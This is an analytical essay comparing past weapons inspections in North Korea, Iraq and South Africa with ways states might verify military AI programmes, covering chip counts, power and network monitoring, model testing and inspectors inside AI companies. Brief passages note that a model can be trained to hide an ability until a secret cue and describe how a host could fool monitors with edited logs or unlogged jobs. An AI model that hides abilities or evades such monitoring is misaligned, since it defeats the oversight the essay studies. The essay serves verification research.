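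### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Inspections had already increased suspicion of North Korea before anyone visited Kumchang-ri. In 1992 the country told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear centre. The agency's samples did not fit that account. American satellite images also showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, which North Korea would not let the inspectors examine. After a crisis that came close to war, North Korea committed in the 1994 Agreed Framework to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

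IAEA inspectors then monitored the freeze at Yongbyon, while American intelligence looked for secret work elsewhere. Froscher (2019), who was a CIA analyst and manager during the freeze, writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the search was a fundamentally different and harder task, because analysts were looking in unknown places for activities that might not exist.

Suspicion fell on a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines there in 1989. The military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was working at the site, and the piles of excavated soil suggested that the complex had enough room for a reactor. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, identified it as a copy of Yongbyon's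 plutonium plants.

Other American agencies were less sure. Froscher suspects that the DIA was influenced by its own expectations, since its director had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would go on building weapons whatever it signed. He warns that analysts who are certain a secret site exists are likely to believe they have found one.

North Korea said that the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. It eventually settled for food aid, which Froscher puts at 400,000 tons and the Nuclear Threat Initiative at 600,000. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States also promised a project to help grow potatoes, but insisted that the food was purely humanitarian.

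Fourteen Americans went to North Korea in May 1999. The State Department's account, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes unusually good access. After a short tour with a local official, the team spent two days in the underground complex, crossing it several times at its own pace. It measured and filmed every tunnel in the main complex. Most were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there.

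The State Department concluded that Kumchang-ri held neither a reactor nor a plant for extracting plutonium. FAS's *Kumchangni* adds that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. North Korea could still have adapted them with substantial work, so the agreement allowed the Americans to return. They did so a year later, and the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reported that the tunnels were still unfinished and empty. Some reporters wondered whether the North Koreans had fooled the team. According to the Acronym Institute, the department's spokesman, James Rubin, replied that there had been no deception.

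The visit settled suspicions about the tunnels but not about other nuclear work in North Korea. In November 1999, nine members of Congress reported "significant evidence" of other undeclared nuclear work, including attempts to buy equipment for enriching uranium. The North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker, U.S. House of Representatives* (1999) also gave an estimate of 8,000 underground structures in the country, of which the visit had cleared one.

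The suspicion about enrichment turned out to be better founded. In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of running an enrichment programme, and a senior official gave an ambiguous reply that they took as an admission. Fuel deliveries stopped, and the Agreed Framework collapsed within months. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Much remains uncertain about where it enriches uranium. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister named Kusong, a city near Kumchang-ri, as one of the sites. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the United States protested because it believed he had used American intelligence.

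### Iraq, 1991–2003

The IAEA had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear material for years before the Gulf War of 1991, but it did not discover the country's very large secret weapons programme until after the war. Part of the programme was at a site IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Froscher writes that the discovery stunned the agency, and it helps explain why the IAEA pressed North Korea so hard a year later.

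The United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. Their inspectors could choose sites, take documents, question staff and install cameras. From 1994, some worked from a permanent monitoring centre in Baghdad. They supervised the destruction of missiles, tens of thousands of chemical munitions and, in 1996, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam.

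Iraq denied for four years that it had ever made biological weapons. UNSCOM then traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and found that it had bought far more than its hospitals could use. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons, and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Kelly, who advised UNSCOM, compares Iraq with the Soviet Union, because both governments denied everything until an important defector exposed them and then admitted only part of the truth. The comparison slightly understates what the inspectors achieved, since Iraq admitted producing the agents before Kamel fled.

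These lies made it hard to believe Iraq when it later told the truth. In the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons, with no inspectors present and few records, so it could not prove its later declaration that nothing was left. Inspectors could dig up bomb fragments and test the soil for chemicals, but they could not work out exactly how much Iraq had poured away.

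The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. Patricia Lewis, writing about nuclear disarmament, uses Iraq as an example to warn that without verification, a few national intelligence agencies are left to judge whether a state is complying. While the inspectors were away, the American agencies treated the shortage of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

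Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had carried out more than 700 inspections by the following March. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the biological, chemical and missile inspections, was more cautious, saying that Iraq had not answered all the questions about its old weapons and that his teams would need some more months. On 16 March the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left two days later, and the invasion began that week.

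After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country with no host government to obstruct it. In its main report, published in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme by about 1996. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions, but judged that Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. American officials had therefore been wrong about what Iraq possessed, but they had some reason to worry about what it would do later, which an inspection could not have settled.

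The inspections in Iraq succeeded as fact-finding. Robert Kelley worked as a nuclear inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and the summary of his *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) by its publisher, SIPRI, treats all three cases as successes. But the Iraq inspections failed to persuade the US government, whose opinion mattered most. It is hard to know how many American officials any report could have persuaded, because the administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam.

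### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh when its president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered their destruction in February 1990. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and IAEA inspections began that November. The agency's members wanted it to check both the declared material and whether South Africa's declaration was complete.

Uranium made this question easier to answer than it would have been for bacteria. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant divides its uranium into a product with more of this isotope and waste with less, and apart from losses, the two must together contain as much uranium-235 as went in. If *F* is the amount of natural uranium fed in, *P* the amount of product, and *x* and *w* the fractions of uranium-235 in the product and the waste, then

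*P* = *F*(0.00711 − *w*) / (*x* − *w*)

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a product that is 90% uranium-235. It made about 347 kilograms of product if the waste contained 0.4% uranium-235, and about 458 kilograms if the waste contained 0.3%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in old records of the waste could therefore hide about 111 kilograms of product, enough for at least one simple bomb.

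The IAEA's first calculations showed this kind of discrepancy at the pilot plant that had made the uranium for the bombs. Its team went through many thousands of operating records, including those of shutdowns, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work brought the gap within the normal uncertainty for old records. The agency gave lower priority to another discrepancy, at a larger plant designed to make uranium too weakly enriched for bombs, and had not yet resolved it.

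In September 1992, after inspectors had thoroughly checked the uranium, the agency reported no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. South Africa had still not officially told the agency about the bombs. The declaration was accurate because South Africa had returned all the bomb uranium to its civilian atomic energy corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, and had decontaminated the weapons factory by then.

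De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, and two IAEA staff visited some of its main buildings the next day. Over the following months, a larger team that included nuclear weapons experts interviewed the people who had run the programme. The team went everywhere it asked to go, including places not on South Africa's list. It found that the amount of highly enriched uranium sent to the weapons factory matched the amount that had come back. It also compared serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with the factory's logbooks. In July, inspectors watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete.

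The evidence had gaps that would have looked damning in Iraq. In the week before the announcement, South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents. It had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experiments, or of how it took apart its first bomb. In a carefully worded conclusion, the IAEA said its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme and that it saw no sign that any sensitive parts had survived intact.

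The gaps did little harm because the bomb uranium mattered most and South Africa could account for it. Designs and casings are of limited use without that uranium, which is very hard to make. Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret, but it could not account for its biological agents in the same way, because anyone with a small surviving culture could grow more. South Africa also invited the inspectors to return to any site connected with the old programme, so the agency could revise its first conclusion.

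### Which conditions mattered?

| Case | What outsiders suspected | Who chose the sites | What visitors found | How beliefs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | A large biological weapons programme | The visitors, but military sites stayed closed | Suspicious equipment and false explanations | Suspicion of past work hardened, and doubt about current work remained |
| Kumchang-ri | A hidden reactor or plutonium plant | The United States, after paying in aid | Empty tunnels | Suspicion of the site faded, and suspicion of the country grew |
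| Iraq | Surviving or revived weapons programmes | The inspectors | Large programmes in the 1990s, then little in 2002–03 | Inspectors became less suspicious, and Washington did not |
| South Africa | Undeclared nuclear material and, after 1993, surviving bomb parts | South Africa listed sites and the IAEA added others | Accounts and facilities that matched the declaration | The IAEA accepted that the programme had ended |

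A specific allegation gives visitors something they can confirm or rule out. The claim about Kumchang-ri was so precise that a few days of measuring could refute it, but for the same reason the result did little to ease wider fears. In South Africa, by contrast, the IAEA began with a general question about completeness, yet it reached the broadest conclusion of the four cases. It could do so because South Africa provided the details itself. Visitors seem to need a precise claim to test, but that claim can be the host's own declaration.

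Visitors had a large say in choosing the sites in all four cases, so site choice can only partly explain why the results differed. The teams in Russia chose every civilian institute they visited but still could not settle the suspicions. Their choice was much less useful because the hosts set each site's boundaries, decided which rooms were open, and ruled out military sites altogether.

Access to people and records mattered most in South Africa. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with outside information, so that each can expose errors in the others. The Americans at Kumchang-ri needed almost no interviews or records, because they found bare rock, which required little explanation. When a reporter asked how North Korea had explained the tunnels, Rubin replied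 that Washington cared about "the facts on the ground" (U.S. State Department transcript). Interviews and records are more important when a building could have several purposes, or when inspectors need to know what happened there years ago.

Outside intelligence helped most in the Soviet case. Kelly considers the defectors' information crucial for choosing sites and judging what officials said. At Kumchang-ri, however, the false suspicion came from intelligence. Defectors can also be wrong. Before the Iraq war, American officials relied heavily on an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The CIA had not questioned him directly. Pasechnik's story was more reliable, partly because visitors could check it at the institutes he had described and because Alibekov later confirmed much of it.

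South Africa clearly wanted the inspectors to believe it, which made the rest of their work easier. North Korea demanded something in return for access to Kumchang-ri, but the visit still answered the question about the tunnels. A host's goodwill may matter less when the question is narrow and visitors can measure the answer themselves. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted the United Nations to believe he had disarmed but wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

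Visiting governments sometimes disbelieve even a sincere host. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme and let the Soviet delegation see the ruins, but Soviet officials needed something to counter the accusations they faced. Washington was also unreceptive to favourable findings in 2003. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they suggest that the visiting government must be willing to accept a favourable answer. In 1999 the Clinton administration had a reason to accept one, because a secret reactor at Kumchang-ri would have wrecked an agreement it wanted to keep.

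## What could an observer check in a military AI programme?

The visits of the 1990s went best when inspectors had a precise claim to test. A promise that military AI is "defensive" would give an observer almost nothing to check, whereas a statement that one building holds 10,000 AI chips is about as easy to check as a declaration of missiles. Most claims a government might make about AI fall between these two.

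| Claim | Relevant evidence | Access needed | Secrets at risk | How long the finding holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This data centre holds N chips | A count, serial numbers and suppliers' records | Entry to the halls | The site's location, layout and size | Until the next delivery or removal, unless cameras and seals cover the equipment |
| No training run exceeded a stated size | Usage logs, power and network records, re-run samples | Monitors beside the chips and a protected place to examine samples | Models, training methods and customers' data | For the period that the records cover |
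| This model was not trained for targeting | Training data and tests of the model | The model and its training history | The model, the data and the observers' own tests | Until someone adjusts the model, possibly within minutes |
| A human must approve each strike | The weapon's design, software and logs | The inside of the weapon | How the weapon works and how to defeat it | Until the next software update |
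| No undeclared site exists | Satellite images, chip sales, electricity records and staff testimony | In principle, the whole country | The power grid, military sites and the observing state's sources | Less and less as new chips arrive |

Three reports examine how states could check such claims. In the 2025 University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that states will be able to spread one training run over many small data centres. They still concluded that a few years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable, but they were much less hopeful about AI in weapons.

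Scher and Thiergart concentrate on finding AI chips, limiting training runs and testing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it leaves out many military uses of AI.

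### Counting the chips

A chip inventory lists every AI chip at a site, with its type, serial number and position. Observers can spot-check it much as New START inspectors checked warheads. Suppose a host declares 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers but has secretly moved 25 servers elsewhere. If observers picked 50 of the declared servers at random to open, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one missing. If they picked 100, the chance would be 88%.

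Supply records provide a separate check on the list, and they are unusually good for AI chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. However, knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are, and owners can resell or smuggle them.

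Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer coded signals from several servers, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. An answer within one millisecond would put the chip less than 150 kilometres away. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) describes an American plan to explore such features. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that chip tracking was still among the proposals before the Senate in November 2026. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method depends on protecting the secret key that identifies each chip.

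Harack and colleagues expect human inspectors to meet less resistance at a data centre than they did at missile plants. An inspector walking through the halls would see the layout, the equipment and its connections, which are what the inspection is meant to check. That seems right for a short visit, but less so for an observer who stays for months.

Harack and colleagues worry more about the number of chips, since inspectors could not examine millions of them in detail at short intervals. They propose that inspectors check all the equipment once at the start, then return to check small parts of it, either at random or because of a repair or a specific doubt.

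Seals and cameras can keep a chip count valid between visits. A tamper-evident seal shows damage if someone opens the server it covers, and cameras record equipment passing through the doors. Neither requires access to what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future and wants cameras, sensors or guards as well.

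Armed forces may object even to a count of their chips, because a list of the sites that hold them is also a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could keep monitored chips in containers and move the containers to undisclosed places, though few people have studied the idea. Observers could not live beside a hidden container, so they would have to rely on instruments inside it.

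### Measuring a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban outright any run above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days.

A host could show that it had kept to the limit by accounting for its chips' time. It would log every job, let observers check the logs and show that too little unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. If observers could account for 95% of the time on those 10,000 chips, the chips could still perform about 5 × 10²³ operations a month in the other 5%. That would be enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in two months, or a run of 10²⁵ in about 19 months. A strict limit therefore requires much more complete accounting than a loose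 one. Observers would also have to add up the unexplained time across sites, in case the host had split one run between them.

Much of the information for these logs already exists. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies that rent out computing power routinely record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much electricity and network capacity the work takes. But the host controls these records and could alter them, so observers need other evidence to check them against.

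**Power monitoring.** A chip's electricity use changes with the work it is doing. A whole data centre's electricity use reveals little about that work, because climate simulations and financial modelling also draw a great deal of power for long periods (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Measurements of individual chips are more informative. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, idling and inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

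Kimpson's monitor was taught to recognise only idling and inference, and it raised an alarm at anything else. In the main test, it detected all 188 training sessions that Kimpson had hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson reports that two other studies from 2026 instead taught their software with examples of training. The software was 97% accurate in one study and 98% in the other, but its detection rate fell below 50% against some disguises that were not in its examples.

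These results come from a small model on a single chip, and a data centre would be much harder to monitor. At Kimpson's rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson included some training in that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training with no sign that it was failing. Observers on site would be especially useful while the recording was made, provided they could also check what software the chips were running.

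Detailed power readings can also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that sampling a chip's power use a thousand times a second can reveal the data the chip is processing, and Kimpson's sensor took almost 200,000 readings a second. A host would probably insist that only alarms, not the readings, leave the building.

**Network monitoring and re-running.** A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Observers could not take the copies home, because they might contain models, patients' records or military plans. Most designs therefore use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash. A check would go like this:

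1. The tap hashes the data that passes and sends only the hashes to the observing state.
2. The host stores the original data.
3. Some time later, the observing state chooses a random sample of the hashes.
4. The host loads the matching data into computers that have no outside connection and that both sides have secured.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat that part of the computation and compare the results.
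6. The observing state learns only whether the sample passed.

The host has to commit to every hash before it knows which ones the observers will choose, so it cannot prepare honest records for the sample alone. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that had falsified 0.1% of its records, however much data there was. The chance would be about 3% if the host had falsified only 0.001%.

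Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway should make the results of a secret computation hard to take out over the network, though it would not stop the computation itself. It works only if no other cable or transmitter connects the site to the outside, which people who can inspect the building are well placed to check.

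Re-running an AI computation can give slightly different results each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate. They would also need somewhere to re-run it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival states would build and guard together, but they say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build one secure enough.

Observers could rely less on these checks if the equipment made large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer text requests, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data that such a run requires. Observers would need to inspect the wiring but not any software. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing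 technology.

### The purpose of a model

Suppose a state trains a model to recognise lorries in aerial photographs, so that officials can plan roads, and truthfully promises that it did not train the model for targeting. The model can probably still find military lorries. It would be more useful for the state to promise something observers could test, such as that the training data included no labelled pictures of weapons, or that the model scores below an agreed level at recognising them.

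According to Baker and colleagues, verification can establish which models, data and code a developer used and whether they pass a given test. They treat deciding whether the test captures governments' concerns as a separate problem, which they describe as still challenging.

If the developer hashed its training data from the start, observers could later use protected computers to repeat parts of the training and confirm that the declared data produced the model. This would not rule out the possibility that the finished model was later trained further somewhere else.

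Observers could also test the model without seeing it, using confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips. Both sides first read and approve the testing program. The host loads its model and the observers load their test pictures, both encrypted. The chip runs the program and releases only the agreed score. It can also produce a hash of the model, which serves as a fingerprint. If a model in use later has the same fingerprint, the observers know it is the one they tested.

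Nvidia sells chips with this feature, but Harack and colleagues note that the company did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that owns the building could attempt such an attack. Running the test in the neutral data centre would reduce that risk, if such a centre existed.

A low score would also be ambiguous, because a developer can train a model to hide an ability until it receives a secret cue in the field. The host, meanwhile, has reason to distrust a secret test, which might be designed to extract information about the model. Harack and colleagues suggest developing public tests that both sides trust and using them to check what the secret tests measure.

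Even a reliable result might not last, because fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with new examples, takes very little computing power. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern completely once copies of a model have spread widely.

### Human approval of strikes

Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they studied. They think states could check such rules only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of serious work. They consider several approaches, all with serious weaknesses.

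A state could build a drone so that its AI has no electronic access to the trigger. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the drone, and their finding would stay true until someone changed the hardware. But the examination would reveal the design, and almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. The signal to fire would also have to come from outside the drone, and another computer could send it instead of a person. Inspectors could also check whether the drone has too little computing power to act alone, but this would reveal the design too, and the evidence would become less convincing as software grew more efficient.

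Inspectors could instead approve a model that always waits for a human decision, then check later that the drone still carries it. But the owner can change the software after the inspectors leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem.

Hardware that could prove which AI model a drone was carrying would help observers. Harack and colleagues know of none that does this securely, and their rough, optimistic guess is that developing it would take several years. Permanently locking one approved model into each drone would prevent forbidden updates, but would also stop the army from fixing faults or adapting to a new enemy.

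An observer could also check what the weapon has done. The weapon would log each strike and its approval, and the host would give the other side hashes of the logs soon afterwards. Months or years later, perhaps once a war was over, neutral examiners would open a sample. This requires little new technology, and the prospect of an examination might deter some violations. However, it would give the other side no warning, and human examiners would learn a good deal about the host's operations. The logs would also be weak evidence of the quality of a decision, since an officer who approved 30 targets in a minute would still leave a record of 30 approvals.

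### Undeclared sites

All the equipment described so far monitors places that observers already know about. Satellites are better suited to finding unknown sites, at least large ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts, and the cooling equipment it needs looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which image-classification software used satellite images to recognise every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample, but missed all four smaller ones.

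A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations and 29 days to complete one of 10²⁴. An agreement with the lower limit would therefore require observers to rule out sites that satellites cannot easily recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state is hiding its data centres, observers could not rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

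Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. If a country has bought 500,000 chips and observers have found 480,000, a covert programme can have no more than 20,000. This reasoning fails if the country also smuggles chips or makes them in secret, and it is weakest for chips sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the chips produced so far may be impossible to trace.

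A government can also rent computing power abroad, which no inspection at home would reveal. In November 2026 the United States tried to close this gap for its own purposes with a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers will also need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Rules like this produce records that could help to expose a covert programme, but companies and one government would hold them, and a rival would have to be given access.

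Electricity records could also expose a large hidden site, but Harack and colleagues point out that a country's power grid is itself sensitive. An observer who asks about a particular substation may, in turn, reveal what their own intelligence service already knows.

People may notice what instruments miss. If 200 people know about a hidden site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. With 20 people, the chance is only 18%, and a careful government would lower it further by choosing people who were less likely to talk.

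The three reports differ on how much to rely on interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. Baker and colleagues think their effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on them, because a host can keep knowledgeable staff away from interviewers. The Soviet biological programme fits all three views. Its defectors were invaluable, but the programme had run for more than fifteen years before the first of them reached Britain.

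### What is ready in 2026

| Aid | State of development in late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Usable now | Permission, and enough inspectors |
| Sales and usage records | Companies already keep them | Independent checks, and chips that report their location |
| Power monitoring of single chips | Laboratory experiments | Trials at scale with far fewer false alarms |
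| Network taps and re-running | Designs and a small pilot | A full-scale system, and a neutral place to re-run samples |
| Tests on protected chips | The feature is on sale | Security against a determined state |
| Proof of which model a weapon carries | Concepts | The hardware itself |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures. Both projects are much smaller than a working data centre.

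Estimates of how long the rest would take vary widely. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. They expected devices attached to existing equipment to come first, perhaps within months, because new security features inside chips would take several years to design and bring into wide use.

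Scher and Thiergart said most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. But they thought engineers could design and test one of them, a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its work, in less than two years. Baker and colleagues considered the methods that rely on people nearly ready, but expected states to be able to get round the technical ones until research had advanced substantially.

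The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found even less agreement on how hard it would be to build verification into computing hardware. The most optimistic experts thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. Much of this disagreement seems to be about security. Many of the components exist, but nobody has shown that together they could withstand a state that controls the site and is determined to cheat.

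### Managed access at a mixed-use data centre

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips. Hospitals and companies rent 9,750 of them, and an army targeting cell uses the other 250 in a locked room. The host has promised that the site holds no more than 10,000 chips and that no training run there will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It wants to protect patients' records, its customers' business and everything in the army's room.

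Before the observers arrive, the two sides agree on what the observers may see, touch and write down. The host also removes any military equipment unrelated to computing. Harack and colleagues recommend always keeping such equipment away from AI sites, so that there are fewer secrets inspectors might see by accident.

In the main halls, staff cover screens and customers' names. The observers count the racks, choose some servers at random and watch technicians open them. The observers also put cameras at the loading doors and seals on the network cabinets. Power sensors and network taps then monitor the chips. Any hospital data that the observers select for re-running stays in a protected part of the building.

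The observers stay outside the army's room and put a meter on its power cable. The meter reports only hourly averages, which are far too coarse to reveal what the chips are computing. At about one kilowatt per chip, 250 chips need roughly 250 kilowatts, so the observers could tell from the meter if the room were running 1,000 chips at full speed. The host also limits the room's network connection to 100 megabits a second, so its chips cannot easily join a large training run in the main halls. At the speed assumed earlier, the room does 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need more than three years to reach the limit on its own.

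Some alarms are inevitable, so Cankaya recommends agreeing in advance on a series of steps that reveal progressively more, until both sides can attribute the event to error or to cheating. Suppose that the power sensors indicate undeclared training on chips that a hospital rents. The hospital may be adapting a model to a new scanner, or a sensor may have failed. The host might first produce the hospital's usage log, then submit part of the work for re-running, and finally let the observers question the technicians. Without an agreed procedure, a dishonest host could blame every alarm on a fault, and a suspicious observer could assume the host was cheating whenever equipment failed.

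These arrangements would give the observers good evidence about both of the host's promises, but very little about the targeting cell. The hospital's software for finding tumours and the army's software for finding vehicles could both be adapted from the same image model. A model with 10 billion weights takes up about 20 gigabytes, so even the restricted connection could carry it into the locked room in less than half an hour. Fine-tuning it on a billion small pieces of data would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations by a common rule of thumb, and the computers in the room could do that in ten minutes.

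Dual use is a bigger problem here than it was with missiles, because neither the chips nor the original model would look different after being put to military use. The inspection should reassure the observers' government if it mainly feared a giant training run, but if it feared the targeting cell, its observers would need to see inside the locked room, which the host has most reason to keep closed.

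## Would inspectors inside AI companies expose a covert project?

Inspectors inside an AI company would have a good chance of exposing a forbidden project there, especially one that needed thousands of chips and dozens of the company's researchers. They would learn much less about work that an army or an intelligence agency did in its own buildings. Several proposals from 2026 would still put outsiders inside the companies, partly because a person can ask about the purpose of a computation, which power readings don't show.

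### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" as a way for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Each country would send inspectors to the other's frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The inspectors would work alongside staff in the laboratories and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the equipment by hand.

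The inspectors could also read and search the company's messages, work logs, code and compute records, but they couldn't edit them or start or stop computing jobs. AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, could search the records for possible violations, which the inspectors would then investigate.

Inspectors would mainly check compliance with a limit on automated AI research, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement. They would look first at the jobs that used the most compute and check whether these were meant to make models more capable. They would also check how long AI agents worked unsupervised, how much compute the company spent on running models internally, and whether any AI had started a training run or approved a release without a person involved.

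Other rules would cover post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model that has already learned from general data. Inspectors would measure how much a model improved during this stage, and the agreement could forbid releasing a model that had improved too much. Inspectors could also examine the training data to see which skills it was meant to teach. An agreement might allow safety training and narrow scientific work but restrict general skills such as using a computer.

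Suppose a log lists a job on 5,000 chips as safety training. An inspector could read the code and what the team had written about the job, sample the data, and ask the engineers to explain the results. If the job was really meant to build a better hacking model, the company would have to falsify all of this consistently. The instruments described earlier can show that training took place, but they rarely give this much evidence of its purpose.

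AI Frontiers claims that none of this needs new technology, pointing out that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. The claim is fairly convincing for a company that is cooperating. But companies built these systems to track their own staff and research, and one that wanted to deceive inspectors could run jobs outside the logging system or hand over edited logs. To confirm that the logs account for every chip, inspectors would still need the kinds of metering and re-running that aren't ready yet.

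The proposal also compares its inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads by hand. Those inspectors had a declared number to check, whereas inspectors at AI companies would have to judge whether an experiment counts as forbidden research. For example, training that makes a model follow safety instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for other purposes. With read-only access, inspectors could report a breach but not stop it, so enforcement would depend on the host government or the other side's threat to leave the deal.

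### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, also begins with an agreement between the United States and China, but would make all AI research public. Under its "Plan A", which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the two countries reach the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040.

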